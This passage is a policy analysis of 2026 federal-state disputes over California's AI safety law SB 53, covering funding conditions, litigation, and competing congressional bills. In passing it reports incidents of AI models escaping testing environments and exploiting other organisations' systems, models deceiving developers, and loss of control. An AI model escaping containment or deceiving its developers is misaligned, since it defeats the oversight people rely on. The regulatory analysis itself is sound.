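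California would have a weak argument that the threat to its federal funding amounts to compulsion. When the Supreme Court found compulsion in 2012, the states stood to lose Medicaid funding worth more than 10 per cent of their budgets. California stands to lose $440 million, less than 0.2 per cent of its budget of more than $300 billion. Because the sum is so small, the threat is also easier for California to resist.

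NTIA has not yet carried out the threat. In March 2026 it postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it decided to spend some of the $21 billion left over nationwide on homes and businesses that still lacked service, and to deal with other uses once it knew what that would cost. This round could take up to 277 days, until June 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that by the end of September six senators from both parties had asked NTIA to issue the guidance immediately.

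California had trouble getting its construction money. NTIA did not approve the state's plan until July 17, 2026, when Illinois was the only other state still waiting. When members of Congress from California complained about the delay, Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, blamed anomalies in the maps of eligible locations.

In November the state accepted $1.4 billion while disputing some of the conditions attached to it. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that California still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area. Consumer advocates had urged Newsom to refuse the money because they feared the conditions would nullify those laws. The dispute concerns telecoms rules, not SB 53, but it suggests that California might respond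 to an AI condition in the same way, by taking the money and contesting the terms.

### The task force and the commerce argument

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). The task force cannot suspend a state law by itself. The law firm Baker Botts describes a slow process in which the Commerce Department refers a law, the Justice Department sues and a judge decides whether to block it. The referral is optional, because the order lets the task force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it.

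The order first suggests arguing in these suits that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for California against farm groups that had challenged a state law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, but the justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A challenger can still win by showing that a law's burden on interstate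 commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, though the justices disagreed about how to weigh the two.

SB 53 would probably survive this test. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian. The burden is mostly documents and reports, while the intended benefit is protection from disasters that could kill or injure dozens of people. The government could argue that the benefit is speculative, but under *Ross* it could not win just by showing that companies nationwide had changed their practices.

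The act's definition of a frontier developer is more vulnerable. California's pork law applied to sales within the state, but SB 53's definition covers anyone who trains a large enough model, without mentioning sales in California. The majority in *Ross* distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate out-of-state dealings by people with no connection to the state. A developer with no Californian customers, staff or computers could rely on that distinction, but it would be hard to find one among the large companies that SB 53 mainly regulates.

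### The Colorado case

The Justice Department first challenged a state AI law in court by joining a private suit in Colorado. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued on April 9, 2026 to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. Two weeks later the department asked to intervene, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the court granted the request, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). Colorado promised not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

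The federal government thus helped xAI win a reprieve before any judge had ruled on the law. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law, but this was accurate only for suits the government starts itself.

The case offers little guidance on SB 53. Equal protection concerns how a law treats different groups of people, and SB 53 does not distinguish people by race or sex. The department's complaint also did not rely on the interstate commerce argument, so that argument remains untested against an AI law.

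### The free speech challenge in California

A private lawsuit in California poses a more serious risk to SB 53. xAI is also challenging AB 2013, a 2024 state law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, is too vague, and takes the company's trade secrets.

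The outcome may depend on how strictly the courts examine such laws. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that its law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. California argues that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which a state can require more easily. In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge also found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

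xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Columbia University's Knight Institute, which works on free speech, supported California in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026). It argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the Justice Department does not appear to have intervened as it did in Colorado.

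xAI's argument could reach well beyond training data. The company wants to confine the relaxed test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a sale. If the courts agreed, LawAI warns, SB 53's transparency requirements would be open to question too. Safety frameworks and risk assessments are not advertisements, so California would have to defend them under a stricter test.

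The Ninth Circuit's November ruling on California's climate disclosure rules suggests that courts could uphold some parts of SB 53 and block others. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges more readily accept rules that make companies report their own measurements than rules that make them forecast future harm, SB 53's incident reports would be more likely to survive than its catastrophic-risk assessments.

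No federal lawsuit against SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, a year after Trump signed the order. The order also did not stop other states from legislating. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press in June that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, with Republicans among the sponsors.

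## The 2026 federal bills and California's stricter plans

The December order required two White House advisers to recommend a national AI law, and the administration published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. Under the framework, Congress would preempt most state AI laws and leave oversight of AI development to existing agencies that regulate particular industries. States would keep authority over a few subjects, such as child safety, fraud, zoning and their own purchases of AI.

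SB 53 falls under none of those subjects, and no existing federal agency had clear authority to demand safety frameworks or incident reports from AI developers. A law based on the framework would therefore have displaced SB 53 and put little in its place, which is nearly what the moratorium would have done.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Mythos had unprecedented hacking ability, and Trahan had long wanted more oversight of AI.

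On June 4, the sponsors released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. It would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. States could still regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it, and could enforce general laws such as those on privacy, civil rights and product liability.

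The draft would create federal duties closely modelled on SB 53, so the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize". It says the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of the state's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override SB 53 at all. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

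Under the draft, California could no longer enforce most of SB 53. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. SB 53's safety frameworks govern those decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) also predicts that the clause will most affect SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts. It is less clear whether the draft would block SB 53's incident-reporting rules, since many incidents would happen after release, when states could still regulate. The whistleblower chapter might survive because it governs employment more than model development.

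It is still fair to say the bill would "federalize" the duties themselves, since companies would owe similar ones under federal law and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce them. The federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, as would the preemption clause, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53 would remain on the books, so California could presumably start enforcing it again once the preemption clause expired.

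The federal duties would be stricter than California's in some ways. Large developers would need an outside audit every six months, whereas SB 53 requires none, and companies would have to report some safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. But the draft doesn't require reports of incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and it exempts developers with $50 million or less in revenue. Its whistleblower section protects only employees who report violations of federal law, while SB 53 also protects those who report a serious danger even if no law was broken.

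Newsom's signing letter set a test for national standards, that they be at least as strong as SB 53. The draft came closer to meeting it than any earlier federal proposal. If SB 53's whistleblower chapter survived, the draft's main shortfalls would be that it didn't require deception reports and that it exempted smaller developers.

### National powers for state powers

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. They also thought that only a bipartisan law would outlast changes of government. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, added the familiar warning that a patchwork of state laws would make America fall behind China.

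OpenAI had proposed much the same trade two days earlier. Its blueprint called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Bullock, who works on AI law and had criticised the 2025 moratorium compromise, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI. He argues that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise AI developers closely. SB 53 lets companies decide how much to disclose, and xAI complies by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these documents and license the auditors. Illinois requires audits but has no licensing system. Developers there choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient.

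The draft would also give the government a legal process for dealing with dangerous models. On June 12, a week after its release, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thought the decision might have been justified but objected that officials had improvised it, using powers designed for other purposes.

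He nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would preempt too much. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to interpret it. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the court treated the ban as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

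Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. He expected the dangers of AI to grow and states to respond faster than Congress, as they had before. If Congress passed the draft, the modest rules of 2026 might stay in place while the technology advanced. He said he would accept a narrower trade in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

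The draft's benefits were also less certain than its drawbacks. States would lose power immediately, while the federal rules would depend on a Commerce Department led by Howard Lutnick, who had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. States would regain their powers after three years, which the draft's backers could cite in its defence, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could renew the ban.

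California's House members disagreed about the draft. Scott Peters, a San Diego Democrat, joined Obernolte in releasing it and called it "an encouraging first step" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. Sara Jacobs, another San Diego Democrat, later helped write a rival bill that let states pass stricter laws.

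### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill with Trahan among its co-sponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. SB 53's whistleblower chapter would survive, and AB 2013 probably would too, since its training-data summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. But unlike the ban in the June draft, this one has no end date.

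The effect on the rest of SB 53 depends on the word "new", which neither the preemption section nor the bill's definitions explain. It could refer to duties that a state creates after the bill becomes law. SB 53 would then stay in force, but California could not strengthen its rules in those areas. It could also refer to duties that go beyond federal law, in which case California would lose any rule stricter than the federal one. The second reading seems slightly more likely because the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

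The bill also bans state rules for developers of AI models of any size, but its federal duties apply only to developers of models above the same computing threshold as SB 53's, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models may not reach. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it. If a smaller model became dangerous, the federal reporting duties would not apply to it, and California could not create its own.

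Within its scope, the bill is stronger than SB 53. A developer would have to report losing control of a frontier model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack if the models involved were large enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need licensed assessors to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

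The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison. SB 53 does not give California a comparable power.

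### California's new laws and proposals

While Congress considered these bills, California extended its own rules. Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In an executive order on September 18, he told state agencies to speed up work on both laws. The order also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety rules and consider how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models.

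The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- let the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now write their own;
- require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting and require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models;
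- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these proposals is law. SB 813 and AB 1405 establish who can conduct outside oversight, but the recommendations would make that oversight mandatory. The state would almost certainly need new legislation to order shutdowns or limit how companies use AI to build AI.

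The proposals support Bullock's warning about future state laws. Five months after the June draft, California wanted to regulate AI development in ways that the draft would have blocked for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably block the testing and reporting proposals. It does not list shutdown orders or limits on self-improvement among the subjects that states may not regulate, but a company could argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal emergency process.

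Bonta also sued OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face hack. Neither the June draft nor the July bill would stop California from suing AI companies under laws that apply to every business. Under either, the state would keep some power to act after an incident but have much less power to set rules beforehand.

### Why Newsom became less cautious

Newsom's administration now proposes outside checks and shutdown plans like those in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, along with state powers that SB 53 lacks. This is only a partial reversal, because he had objected to SB 1047's narrow scope, and the new baseline standards would cover all AI companies. But he is no longer willing to let the companies write their own standards, as he was in 2025.

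The state says it is acting because the risks have become clearer. Its announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems, as well as the companies' efforts to have AI build new AI. The timing fits this explanation. The OpenAI hack became public in July, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, and Newsom issued his order in September.

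Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. The November announcement reads partly like a campaign document. In it, Newsom accused Trump of leaving "AI regulation up to the companies themselves", which was an exaggeration given what the administration had done to Fable 5 in June. Within weeks, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

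The incidents explain the policy better than Newsom's ambition does, because others with no stake in his career, including OpenAI, members of Congress from both parties and the Trump administration, moved in the same direction. Ambition may better explain the attacks on Trump. It may also have made the proposals easier to publish, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and will not have to negotiate them with the legislature or carry them out. The next governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bills.

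### Bills that keep stronger state laws

The day after California published its recommendations, Sara Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy welcomed that it left Utah room to write its own safeguards. Republican governors had made a similar case for state authority when they opposed the moratorium.

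By December 4 the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had released a full discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, much as California had proposed. Most provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

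Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws. Under that version, California could keep SB 53 and adopt its November proposals. The bill lost its Republican sponsor, Obernolte, over the change, at least for now. Hashim and colleagues report that he is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get federal approval before releasing advanced models and would also leave stronger state laws in place.

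Congress has not passed any of these bills. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Democrats will control the next Congress, which makes a federal law barring stricter state AI rules less likely. They will still need Republican help to pass federal minimum standards that states can exceed, because of the Senate filibuster and Trump's veto. Trump asked for preemption in his March framework, and companies that want a single set of rules will have little reason to support a federal law that lets California add its own.
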